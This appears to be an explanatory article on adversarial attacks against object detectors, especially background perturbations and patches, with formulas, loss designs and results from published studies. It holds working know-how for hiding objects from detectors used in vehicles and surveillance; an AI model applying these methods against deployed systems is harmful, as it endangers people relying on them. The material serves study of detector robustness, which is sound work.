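# Background attacks on object detectors and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks

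## How object detectors work and what an adversarial attack does to them

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class ("bottle", "person") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and surveillance systems use such networks, and someone who can alter the image can make them fail, even without altering the object. In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) filmed an unaltered bottle of cola in front of an LED screen. The detector YOLOv5m detected the bottle in every frame of clean footage. It detected the bottle in 92.7% of frames when the screen showed random noise, and in none when the screen showed a pattern optimised against YOLOv5m.

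Experiments of this kind began with image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change, computed to maximise the network's prediction error, could make a classifier mislabel an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) credited the earlier work with showing that the effect also carries over between architectures, and pointed out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause. (Attacks on machine learning are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019),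 mentions an earlier case study on a spam filter.) Attacks on detectors followed from 2017, when Cihang Xie and colleagues published one that worked against the detector Faster R-CNN.

The cola experiment changed only the background, which is every pixel outside the object under attack. A background attack optimises or deliberately selects those pixels and leaves the object's own pixels unchanged. The pattern on the screen removes the kind of scene in which the detector was trained to detect bottles, and adds pixels computed to lower the bottle's score. The second effect depends on the internals of one particular network and may weaken on a detector whose internals the attacker never saw, but images optimised against one network often fool others. How much each effect contributes to the damage on an unseen detector is hard to determine, and depends on what a detector computes and how an attacker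 exploits that computation.

### From pixels to boxes

The detector receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns this grid into feature maps, which are coarser grids whose numbers represent edges, textures and, deeper in the network, parts of objects. Developers seldom train a backbone from scratch. According to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the backbone is often a popular classifier, such as VGG16, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two detectors with otherwise different designs can therefore share a backbone, and an attack that corrupts the backbone's features in one is then likely to work on the other.

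The detector computes many candidate boxes from the feature maps. Typically, it lays grids of several scales over the image, and each cell predicts boxes for objects whose centre falls inside it. A candidate consists of the box's centre position, width and height, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object, and one probability for each class. Most candidates contain nothing of interest. The detector discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may overlap heavily because they all respond to the same object. The detector then keeps the most confident of these and deletes the rest, a step known as non-maximum suppression.

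Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold, and the choice affects the results considerably. In a computer simulation by Lian and colleagues with no attack, the small detector YOLOv5n found an ordinary car against a plain grey background in 89.2% of frames at a threshold of 0.25 and in 57.8% at 0.55. To hide an object, an attacker only needs to lower its score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.24 is enough.

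Detectors differ in how they produce their boxes. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a region proposal network to mark places likely to hold an object, then refines each box and assigns its class. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict coordinates and classes directly, in one pass. Detection transformers, such as DETR and its successors, rely on attention, which lets any part of the image influence the features of any other part. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve detection transformers, ranging from 40 million to over a billion parameters.

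Backbones also come in different families. A convolutional network builds its features from local filters, while a vision transformer uses attention between image patches. The type of detector does not determine the type of backbone. For example, a common version of DETR, a transformer-based detector, has a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50.

### Overlap, mAP and detection rate

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes people have drawn. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. If the detector's box is 40 pixels off, the overlap drops to 0.43. The usual cut-off is 0.5, so only the first box would count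 as correct, provided its class is also right.

Suppose a test set contains two bottles. The detector puts a correct box on one with confidence 0.9, misses the other, and mistakes a vase for a bottle with confidence 0.6. Precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 1/2. Recall, the share of real bottles that it found, is also 1/2. Average precision combines the two by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and, each time recall rises, adding the precision at that point multiplied by the rise. The first box has a precision of 1 and raises recall from 0 to 0.5. The box on the vase doesn't raise recall, so the average precision is 0.5. If the detector had been more confident about the vase than the bottle, the correct box would have ranked second, with a precision of 1/2 at that point, and the average precision would have been 0.25.

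Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes, and a lower mAP under attack means a stronger attack. Some papers report it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100, and they use different overlap cut-offs. Lian and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.689 at a cut-off of 0.5 for the detector YOLOv5x on clean images from COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 object classes. The mAP on the same images was 0.507 when averaged over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

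For a video that shows a single object, detection rate is the share of frames in which the detector finds that object, which amounts to recall. False detections do not affect it, so a detector that drew boxes all over the picture could have a perfect detection rate and a very low mAP.

Both groups also report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. For attacks that hide objects, Chow and colleagues count the share of previously detected objects that no box covers any longer. Lian and colleagues divide the fall in mAP or detection rate by its value on clean images. When the baseline is a clean image, any harm that plain noise would have done also counts as success for the attack.

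### Attacking with the gradient

Training adjusts a detector's parameters to lower its loss, a number that grows with the detector's errors. The loss has three parts, which measure errors in whether an object is present, where its box lies and which class it belongs to. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient, which consists of the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. If the derivative for a pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. Together, these derivatives show how to change the image to raise the loss fastest.

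The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the original image and x′ is the adversarial one. L(x) is the loss on x given the correct labels, and ∇L(x) is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. Almost every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

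With three pixel values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.02, 0.1) and ε = 0.01, the changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by roughly 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.0042. This rise is small, but the contributions add up, and a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million values to change. Wiyatno and colleagues note that early explanations of adversarial examples focused on this near-linear response of deep networks to their input. In the best-known example of the method, a faint perturbation to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon with high confidence.

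The arithmetic holds only close to x, because the gradient changes as the image does. The iterated attack takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ]

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection. When the change to each pixel value is capped at ε, Π sets any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit.

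Chow and colleagues apply this scheme to YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and cause different failures by choosing different losses. To hide objects, they compute the objectness loss as if the correct output contained no objects, and change the image to lower it. Changing the image to raise the same loss makes the detector report many objects that are not there. Another version lowers the loss for a wrong class while keeping the boxes in place, so that the detector labels stop signs as umbrellas. The 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues was less general. It optimised towards a random wrong class for each region proposal, so it could not be used directly on single-stage detectors, which have no region proposals.

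An attacker who has a detector's gradients can destroy most of its accuracy. Yahn and colleagues reduced DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP, out of 100, on COCO. The attack took ten steps and about 1.5 seconds of computing per image. Their perturbation budget was 0.031 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Their method adds to the iterated attack a map, learned during the attack, that strengthens or weakens the perturbation at each pixel. Accuracy can collapse without this map, too. In their comparison on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, the simpler attack by Chow and colleagues reduced YOLOv3 from 83.43 to 0.56 mAP with the same budget.

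### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attack's budget can limit the change to each pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of pixels that change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the strict sense of "adversarial example", in which the distance between the original and adversarial images is so small that people may take them for the same picture.

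A patch is a visible change to a limited region, such as a sticker on a car or a print on a shirt, and its colours can be as bright as the attacker likes. It works as an attack because people still recognise the car or the wearer while the detector does not. The screen behind the cola bottle is closer to a patch than to an imperceptible perturbation, but it surrounds the object without covering it. Results under the two kinds of limit are hard to compare, because one lets the attacker change nearly every pixel by up to 0.031, while the other lets the attacker repaint half the picture but not touch the rest.

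The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the target model, the network to be fooled, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and at best sees the outputs. The attacker can instead optimise the image against another network, the surrogate model, and then try it on the target. If the image fools the target, which was not used to make it, the attack has transferred. Yahn and colleagues observe that detector attacks made on a surrogate do poorly when its architecture is unlike the target's, so DETR's fall to 4.1 mAP is weak evidence about what an attacker without DETR's gradients could achieve. The vanished cola bottle was also a white-box result, since the gradients came from YOLOv5m, the same model that then failed to detect the bottle.

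Finally, an attack can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker sets every pixel of an image file exactly and can compute a new perturbation for each image. In a physical attack, the pattern appears on a screen or wall in the scene, so it has to work despite changing light and camera noise. Lian and colleagues simulate such disturbances during optimisation and penalise abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera does not capture properly. Their pattern is also a universal perturbation, meaning that the attacker optimises it over many images and then reuses it on new ones. Chow and colleagues use a universal perturbation in a digital attack, computing it in advance from a training set and adding it to each new image the detector receives.

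## How much detectors depend on the background

Background replacement measures how losing the normal scene affects a detector, without the optimised pixels of the cola experiment. An experimenter cuts out the object, places it on a plain colour, noise or an unrelated photograph, and runs the detector again. This doesn't use any model's gradients, so if the detector now misses the object, an attacker could have caused the same failure without a surrogate model.

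Some dependence on the surroundings is useful because they can show what a blurred or distant object is. *Context in object detection* (2025) reviews more than 265 publications on detectors and context, including some on methods designed to use the surroundings. Detectors without such methods also process the surroundings.

### How the background reaches a box

In a convolutional network, each number in a feature map depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. A single 3×3 filter covers three pixels by three. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, gives the rule for a stack of layers, which works backwards from the last layer to the image:

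rₗ₋₁ = sₗ · rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ)

Here rₗ is the width of the region after layer l, kₗ is the width of that layer's filter, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. The width starts at 1 for a single output value. Three layers of 3×3 filters widen it to 3, 5 and then 7 pixels with stride 1, or to 3, 7 and then 15 with stride 2. Detector backbones have dozens of layers, several of them with stride 2, so the receptive field of a feature in the middle of a small object usually extends far beyond the object's edge. Even when a two-stage detector takes features only from inside a proposed box, those features contain information from the surroundings because earlier layers have already mixed it in.

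This calculation gives the theoretical receptive field, but most of the pixels in it have little effect on the output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian bell curve, because a central pixel can affect the output along many paths and a pixel in the far corner along only one. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) likens the process to diffusion, with the standard deviation of the bell curve reaching about √k pixels after k layers with stride 1 and uniform filters. For 100 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical field is 201 pixels wide but the standard deviation is only about 10, so nearly all the influence comes from within 30 pixels of the centre.

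Researchers can also measure the effective receptive field of a trained network. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) takes the derivative of one feature with respect to every pixel, keeps the positive values and adds them up over many images. An attacker's input gradient is likewise a derivative with respect to every pixel, but of the loss instead of a feature.

Attention has no such built-in falloff with distance. Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, restricts each location to a small set of sampled points, which can still lie outside the object.

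A detector can have access to the background without using it. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) tested whether a detector trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, used the background. Setting the features at road pixels to zero in the second layer of the backbone destroyed some of the information about the foreground objects, so the features of the road and the objects on it were entangled early in the network.

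### Backgrounds replaced without an attack

The early evidence on whole detectors is hard to interpret. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO on photographs, taken from a car, of ordinary stop signs. YOLO found 30% of the signs in the full photographs and 11% after they cropped the pictures to the sign, which they took as a hint that the background carries information. But cropping also makes the sign fill the frame. When they printed the crops and photographed them from half a metre away, YOLO found 65%, so the sign's size in the picture may have caused many of the misses.

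In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argued that detectors "remember" the background in which an object usually appears. Their stickers hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. In digital composites, where lighting and camera matter less, the rates were 89% and 73%. These results suggest that detectors depend on the background, but they only measure how well a sticker works in two places, and the results might differ for an unaltered sign.

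*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, June 2026) ran a far more thorough test. It took 4,952 images from the COCO 2017 validation set, kept the labelled objects in place, and replaced everything around them with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise (soft, cloudy blotches). It also pasted objects into photographs from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 types of scene, using only scenes with no detectable objects of their own. It tested five detectors, all at a confidence threshold of 0.25: Faster R-CNN, the single-stage YOLO26M, and the transformer-based Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE.

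The table gives the change in missed objects relative to the original images. There are two versions for natural scenes. One uses 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from 30 selected classes. The other uses all 4,952 photographs and all 80 classes, and scores one randomly chosen object per photograph.

| Detector | Plain colour | Gradient | Noise | Natural scene, single-object photos | Natural scene, all photos |
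|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +43% | +51% | +67% | +227% | +72% |
| D-FINE | +11% | +20% | +37% | +152% | +57% |
| RF-DETR | +9% | +11% | +23% | +184% | +51% |
| Deformable DETR | +6% | +6% | +24% | +90% | +27% |
| YOLO26M | −3% | +9% | +11% | +159% | +24% |

On average, misses rose by 13% on plain colour, 20% on gradients and 32% on noise. A plain backdrop is much less harmful than a wrong scene, and YOLO26M even missed slightly fewer objects on plain colour than in the original photographs. Faster R-CNN, which has a classic convolutional backbone and no attention, had the largest increase in every column, so a network's reach across the image doesn't predict the damage.

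The large percentages need some care because they are relative to a small number of misses. A detector that misses 5 objects in 100 on the original images and 13 on the new backgrounds has 160% more misses, but it still finds 87 objects, down from 95. Similarly, YOLO26M's misses on single-object photographs rose by 159%, while its average precision stayed at 93% of its original value. Ranking the detectors by the rise in misses can also mislead. Deformable DETR had the smallest rise in the misses column, at 90%, but kept only 81% of its average precision, whereas Faster R-CNN kept 89%.

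The number of missed objects also depends on the choice of scenes. The figures for natural scenes are averages along a scale of how well object and scene go together, and rare extremes count as much as common pairings. When Zlotnikov and colleagues instead grouped the scenes by the spelling similarity of two text prompts, a deliberately meaningless score, misses rose by 40% to 126%, which is probably a better estimate for a scene picked at random. When they grouped the scenes by how often object and scene appear together in COCO captions, misses changed by between −15% and +23%, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the originals. Their conclusion that the loss of detections is robust to the choice of score holds for the fall in the total number of boxes but not for the rise in misses.

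False detections fell in every case, by 37% to 52% on average for the three artificial backgrounds and by 33% to 61% for natural scenes in single-object photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues treat the drop in the number of boxes as part of one pattern, in which an unfamiliar context suppresses the detector's output. But some of the drop follows from the experiment's design, because a plain backdrop contains nothing to mistake for an object and the natural scenes had already passed a check for detectable objects.

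### Missing boxes or low scores

A detector can miss an object because it gives the right box a low score or because it produces no suitable box. Lowering the score threshold recovers the object only in the first case. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that changes in context mainly cause the second kind of failure. They count a candidate as existing if any output box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 and has a score of at least 0.01. They then compare how often a candidate exists with how confident the detector is in cases where one exists both before and after the change.

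In the natural scenes least compatible with the object, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the surviving candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold almost to zero recovered some of the missed objects but left a substantial gap. For artificial backgrounds, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Candidates fell by 8.4% and confidence by 6.3% on noise, and by 2.8% and 3.0% on plain colour.

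Even for natural scenes, the measurement can't quite establish that the detector fails to form boxes. If a new background lowers a box's score from 0.3 to 0.005, the object counts as having lost its candidate, and the confidence average excludes its score. The figures would be the same if the network still located the object internally but then rated the box as almost certainly empty. The test does show that many losses are nearly total and that modest changes to the threshold would not undo them.

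This distinction helps with an older result that seems to contradict *ContextShift*. For *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 unaltered photographs containing objects that a detector had misclassified with high confidence, such as a shark labelled as an aeroplane. To test whether the background caused these errors, they ran Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, on these photographs and on COCO. In each image, they kept the object it detected with the most confidence and replaced everything else with one of six scenes: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain or sky. The probability Mask R-CNN assigned to the object changed little on average, and they concluded that the detector does not use the background.

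Lau and colleagues computed the change by matching the box found in the original image to the box found in the new one. They don't say how they treated an object that had no box in the new image, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose 100 objects start at a probability of 0.95, 10 vanish and the other 90 drop to 0.94. The average drop is 0.01 if the vanished objects are left out, and about 0.10 if they count as zero. If Lau and colleagues left them out, they measured nearly the same thing as the confidence of surviving candidates in *ContextShift*, which also hardly changed, so the two studies don't conflict. If they counted them as zero, their detector lost very few objects, and the studies disagree at least in degree. Their choice of the most confident object would explain part of that disagreement, since an object detected well above the threshold can lose some support from the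 scene and still be detected.

Lau and colleagues also used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, to trace the class score of the top box back to individual pixels in 1,000 images. For most classes, the majority of the score came from inside the box. This is good evidence about how a detector classifies an object it has found. The shark illustrates the same point, because the water around it didn't rule out an aeroplane. But the method starts from a box the detector has already produced, so it can't show how much the scene contributed to producing that box.

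*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) did count vanished objects and found a modest effect. It tested a seal detector on 44 seals, each placed in 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%, and confidence fell by 0.031 on average. It missed 31.8% of the seals on beaches and 18.2% of those among rocks, but almost none in offices, cities or deserts. As with Lau and colleagues, the test included only objects that the detector had first found with some confidence.

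### Why accuracy peaks at middling compatibility

It is odd that a seal should be hardest to find on a beach. *ContextShift* has a similar pattern across many classes. Its compatibility score, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often an object and a type of scene occur together with how often they would by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[ P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p)) ] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

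P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. For example, if 10% of images contain a boat, 1% show a harbour, and boats are as common in harbour images as elsewhere, then 0.1% of images show both and the score is 0. If half of the harbour images contained a boat, 0.5% of images would show both and the score would be about 0.30. Scores range from −1 to 1. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated them by running another detector, YOLO-World, on about 1.8 million Places365 images. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

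They divided the natural composites into five equal groups by this score. From the least to the most compatible group, the loss of candidates was 22.5%, 7.3%, 3.6%, 5.9% and 9.9%. Their explanation for the least compatible group is that a scene that never contains the object gives the detector no support for proposing it. For the most compatible group, they suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about objects in familiar scenes, including their lighting, size and position, and that a pasted object violates these expectations, for example when a boat added to a harbour photograph ends up in the sky.

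They didn't test this explanation directly, and one of their own results suggests it is incomplete. The same curve appears in a weaker form in unmodified COCO photographs, where objects have their natural size, position and lighting. Objects in the most compatible scenes had 8% to 23% more misses than those in the middle group. Another possible explanation is that typical scenes are harder for detectors. Books in a library are packed together and partly hidden, and a seal resembles the rocks it lies on. This fits the seal study, where sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animal's features.

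### Cut edges and mismatched lighting

A composite can have a visible seam around the object, a fringe of the old background, or an object lit from the wrong side. A detector might fail because of these flaws rather than the missing context.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of backgrounds in image classification, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and gave each object a new background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same seams where the object was pasted in, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. A standard ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% with a background of the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Comparing random backgrounds with the original images would have put the effect at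 20 percentage points instead of 6. Across the models tested, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes alone.

*ContextShift* has no identical control, but it has three partial ones. First, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing and brightness matching. The size of the losses changed, but the shape of the compatibility curve stayed the same. Second, every group on the curve has seams, but the middle group lost only 3.6% of its candidates, so seams alone can hardly explain a loss of 22.5%. Third, the team cut out objects, moved them elsewhere in the same photographs and filled the holes with generated texture, and candidates fell by only 0.9%. Those objects kept roughly their original lighting, though, so this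 test is better evidence about edges than about light.

The check on unmodified photographs involved no pasting. Each COCO image was labelled with a scene type, and some 36,000 objects were sorted by their compatibility with the scene. In the least compatible fifth, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth, and average precision was 23% to 35% lower. However, the groups contain different objects, and those in unlikely scenes may also be harder to detect because they are small, half hidden or oddly shaped. Composites avoid this problem by keeping the object the same, but pasting introduces artefacts. Both methods show a clear loss in unlikely scenes, so the dependence on context is very probably real, but its size remains uncertain.

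### The worst background instead of an average one

These figures all come from backgrounds chosen without regard to their effect on the detector. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst case by trying many backgrounds with each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect backgrounds made it label up to 52% of other objects as insects. This search was already a background attack because it selected backgrounds by the model's errors, although it needed no gradients. A random background lowered the same kind of model's accuracy by 13 to 22 points, but that average is a poor guide to what an attacker who can choose the background could do.

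Classifiers have since become more accurate, which may have reduced their dependence on the background. Among the ImageNet models in *Noise or Signal*, the more accurate ones were generally less affected by misleading backgrounds, although they were also better at using helpful ones. *ContextShift* shows that recent detectors still miss objects when the scene changes, though retraining in its experiment reduced this problem. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) extends the test to open-vocabulary detectors, which accept any class name as text, with a benchmark of 42,312 original and altered images.

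Image generators have also made it easier to replace a background without a visible seam. *ObjectCompose* (2024) describes a method that keeps the object and generates a new scene around it from a text prompt. Changing only the prompt gives an ordinary, non-adversarial background. The method can also optimise the generator's internal inputs against a model, producing a natural-looking adversarial scene.

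## Small perturbations confined to the background

An attacker who has a detector's gradients can hide an object from it by changing only the background. Faint changes in a few small regions can be enough. These attacks help to separate the two effects in the cola experiment because they add optimised pixels while removing almost none of the scene.

### The masked gradient step

The attacker marks the pixels that may change with a mask, M, which is 1 on the background and 0 on the object. Each step of the iterated attack then uses only the part of the input gradient where M is 1:

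xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(M ⊙ ∇L(xₜ)) ]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the earlier example with three pixel values, the gradient was (0.3, −0.02, 0.1) and a step of 0.01 raised the loss by about 0.0042. If the first value belongs to the object, the masked gradient is (0, −0.02, 0.1) and the same step raises the loss by about 0.0012. The attack's strength therefore depends on how much of the gradient falls on the background. If a detector's output for an object depended only on the object's own pixels, the gradient would be zero everywhere else and the masked attack could not hide that object.

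A perturbation of the whole image isn't a background attack, because M = 1 everywhere and most of its effect may come from the object's pixels. A patch stuck on the object doesn't count either, even if something in the background activates it. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch on a stop sign that is harmless until a traffic cone appears nearby. The cone is in the background, but the optimised pixels are on the sign. A translucent film on the camera lens also falls outside the definition, because it changes the object's pixels even though it never touches the object.

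### Choosing the losses and the positions

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) used a masked step to make background patches that are hard to see. They attacked the part of a detector that produces candidate boxes in a single pass, which is the region proposal network in Faster R-CNN and the whole network in a single-stage detector.

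Their attack lowers the sum of three losses:

L_class = −Σ log ŝⱼ

L_shape = exp(−Σ dⱼ)

L_false = −Σ log s′ₖ

The class loss and the shape loss cover every candidate j that overlaps a real object by more than 0.5 and has a score above 0.1 for the correct class. In the class loss, ŝⱼ is the candidate's highest score for any wrong class. Each candidate's scores sum to 1, so if ŝⱼ rises to 0.6, the correct class can score at most 0.4. A region proposal network has only two classes, "object" and "background", so attacking it this way makes real objects look like background.

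In the shape loss, dⱼ is the squared error in the candidate's predicted position, width and height. The loss falls from 1 towards 0 as this error grows, so lowering the loss pushes the box off the object. The false-detection loss covers candidates k that touch no real object but overlap one of the patches. It raises s′ₖ, the candidate's highest score for any object class, to make the detector report an object that isn't there. The attacker doesn't need labels drawn by people and can use the detector's output on the clean image instead.

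The gradient also determines where the patches go. Li and colleagues group nearby objects and give each group three patches. They slide windows of several shapes over the image and choose the positions where the total gradient is strongest. The patches can't overlap, and they must stay away from the objects by at least 0.2 times the longest side of the largest object. At each later step, a patch grows slightly in whichever of four directions adds the most gradient.

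They limit visible distortion with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack stops when the PSNR drops below 35 decibels for two-stage detectors or 30 for single-stage ones, after 250 steps, or when no correct candidates remain. These PSNR limits correspond to typical changes of about 4.5 and 8 brightness levels. The perturbation was therefore stronger for single-stage detectors, so their results are not directly comparable with those for Faster R-CNN.

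### White-box results on thirteen detectors

Li and colleagues tested the attack against five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight single-stage detectors, using 2,000 COCO images. As a control, they filled the patches with random noise of equal strength. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for six of the detectors, with the backbone in brackets.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Class loss only | Shape loss only | False-detection loss only | All three |
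|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-152) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| SSD (VGG16) | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv2 (MobileNet) | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

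The full attack reduced mAP by roughly 42% on average in both families. Random noise lowered it by at most 1.8 points on any of the thirteen detectors, and several scored slightly higher with it. The noise disturbed the scene as much as the attack did, so almost all of the damage came from the optimised pattern. The patches were much less effective on detectors other than the one whose gradients were used to optimise them.

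### Distance and object size

The attack was weaker when the patches were farther from the objects. In one example, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152 gradually recovered its detection of a person as the distance grew from 0.2 to 0.6 times the object's longest side. This is consistent with the effective receptive field, in which a pixel's influence fades with distance.

The perturbations lowered mAP far more for small objects than for large ones. Li and colleagues sorted the objects into four groups by size. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, mAP fell from 20.1 to 2.7 in the smallest group, a loss of 87%. It fell from 29.6 to 6.2 and from 39.5 to 14.2 in the next two groups, and from 70.4 to 64.3 in the largest, a loss of 9%.

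The receptive field can also explain this, because its width in pixels doesn't shrink with the object. Suppose influence along a line through the object's centre follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 pixels. About 69% of that influence comes from outside the object if it is 40 pixels wide, compared with less than 0.01% if it is 400 pixels wide.

Background perturbations can also impair the detection of large objects, however. The score for the largest group fell from 72.0 to 43.2 with ResNet-152 and from 68.9 to 47.6 with ResNet-101, but only from 64.1 to 60.7 with the much shallower VGG16. This pattern fits the same explanation, since extra layers widen the receptive field, although the backbones differ in other ways too.

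Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect of size. The minimum distance scales with the object's size, so a patch can be as close as 8 pixels to an object 40 pixels wide but must stay at least 80 pixels from one 400 pixels wide. Small objects were also hard to detect before the attack, so many of them probably had scores that a slight decrease could take below the threshold.

### Hidden objects and false detections

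A detector's mAP can fall even when it still finds every object. Suppose ten images each contain one bottle, and a detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.8 and makes no mistakes. Its average precision is 1. If a patch in each image then makes it report an extra bottle with a confidence of 0.95, the ten false boxes rank above the ten correct ones, and average precision falls to 0.33. Hiding two thirds of the bottles without adding false boxes would lower the score by almost the same amount, so a fall in mAP alone doesn't show whether an attack suppressed correct detections or added false ones.

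The class of the false boxes also matters. If the detector labelled them as vases, they would lower the score for vases and leave the score for bottles unchanged.

Li and colleagues report mAP but not recall, so suppression can only be inferred from the results for each loss used alone. On Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152, the class loss alone brought mAP down to 38.3, close to the full attack's 36.8, while the false-detection loss alone left it at 56.0. This suggests that most of the damage to that detector came from lost objects. On SSD and the two YOLO models, the false-detection loss alone did nearly as much damage as all three losses together, or slightly more, so extra boxes could account for most of the fall. Neither inference is secure, because a perturbation optimised for one kind of error can also cause others.

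Li and colleagues also tried to make the eight single-stage detectors report people in the background. mAP fell by only about 8%, and they concluded that producing false detections of a chosen class is harder than producing arbitrary ones. But mAP is a misleading measure of this attack, because false "person" boxes can lower the score of only one of the 80 classes, and so can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. The actual falls ranged from 1.9 to 7.9 points, so the perturbation must have lowered the scores of other classes too, and the number of false "person" detections can't be determined from mAP.

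### Visible patches in the corner

Other researchers allowed the change to be visible and used patches, usually in a fixed place. In the conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues (2019) contrast their carefully placed patches with a visible one that is always in the top left corner.

The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the corner of 416 by 416 pixel PASCAL VOC images, covering less than 6% of each image. For each attacked class, they used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. The attack lowered the class's score at the real objects' locations and did not try to create false detections.

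Saha and colleagues also deleted every false detection that overlapped the patch before computing mAP, because a patch could lower the score by attracting many false boxes to itself without affecting the detection of real objects. The adversarial patch still lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42. The score was 76.33 with a white patch, 76.20 with random noise, and 75.93 with a patch containing an out-of-context image, so covering the corner or adding something unexpected there did almost no harm.

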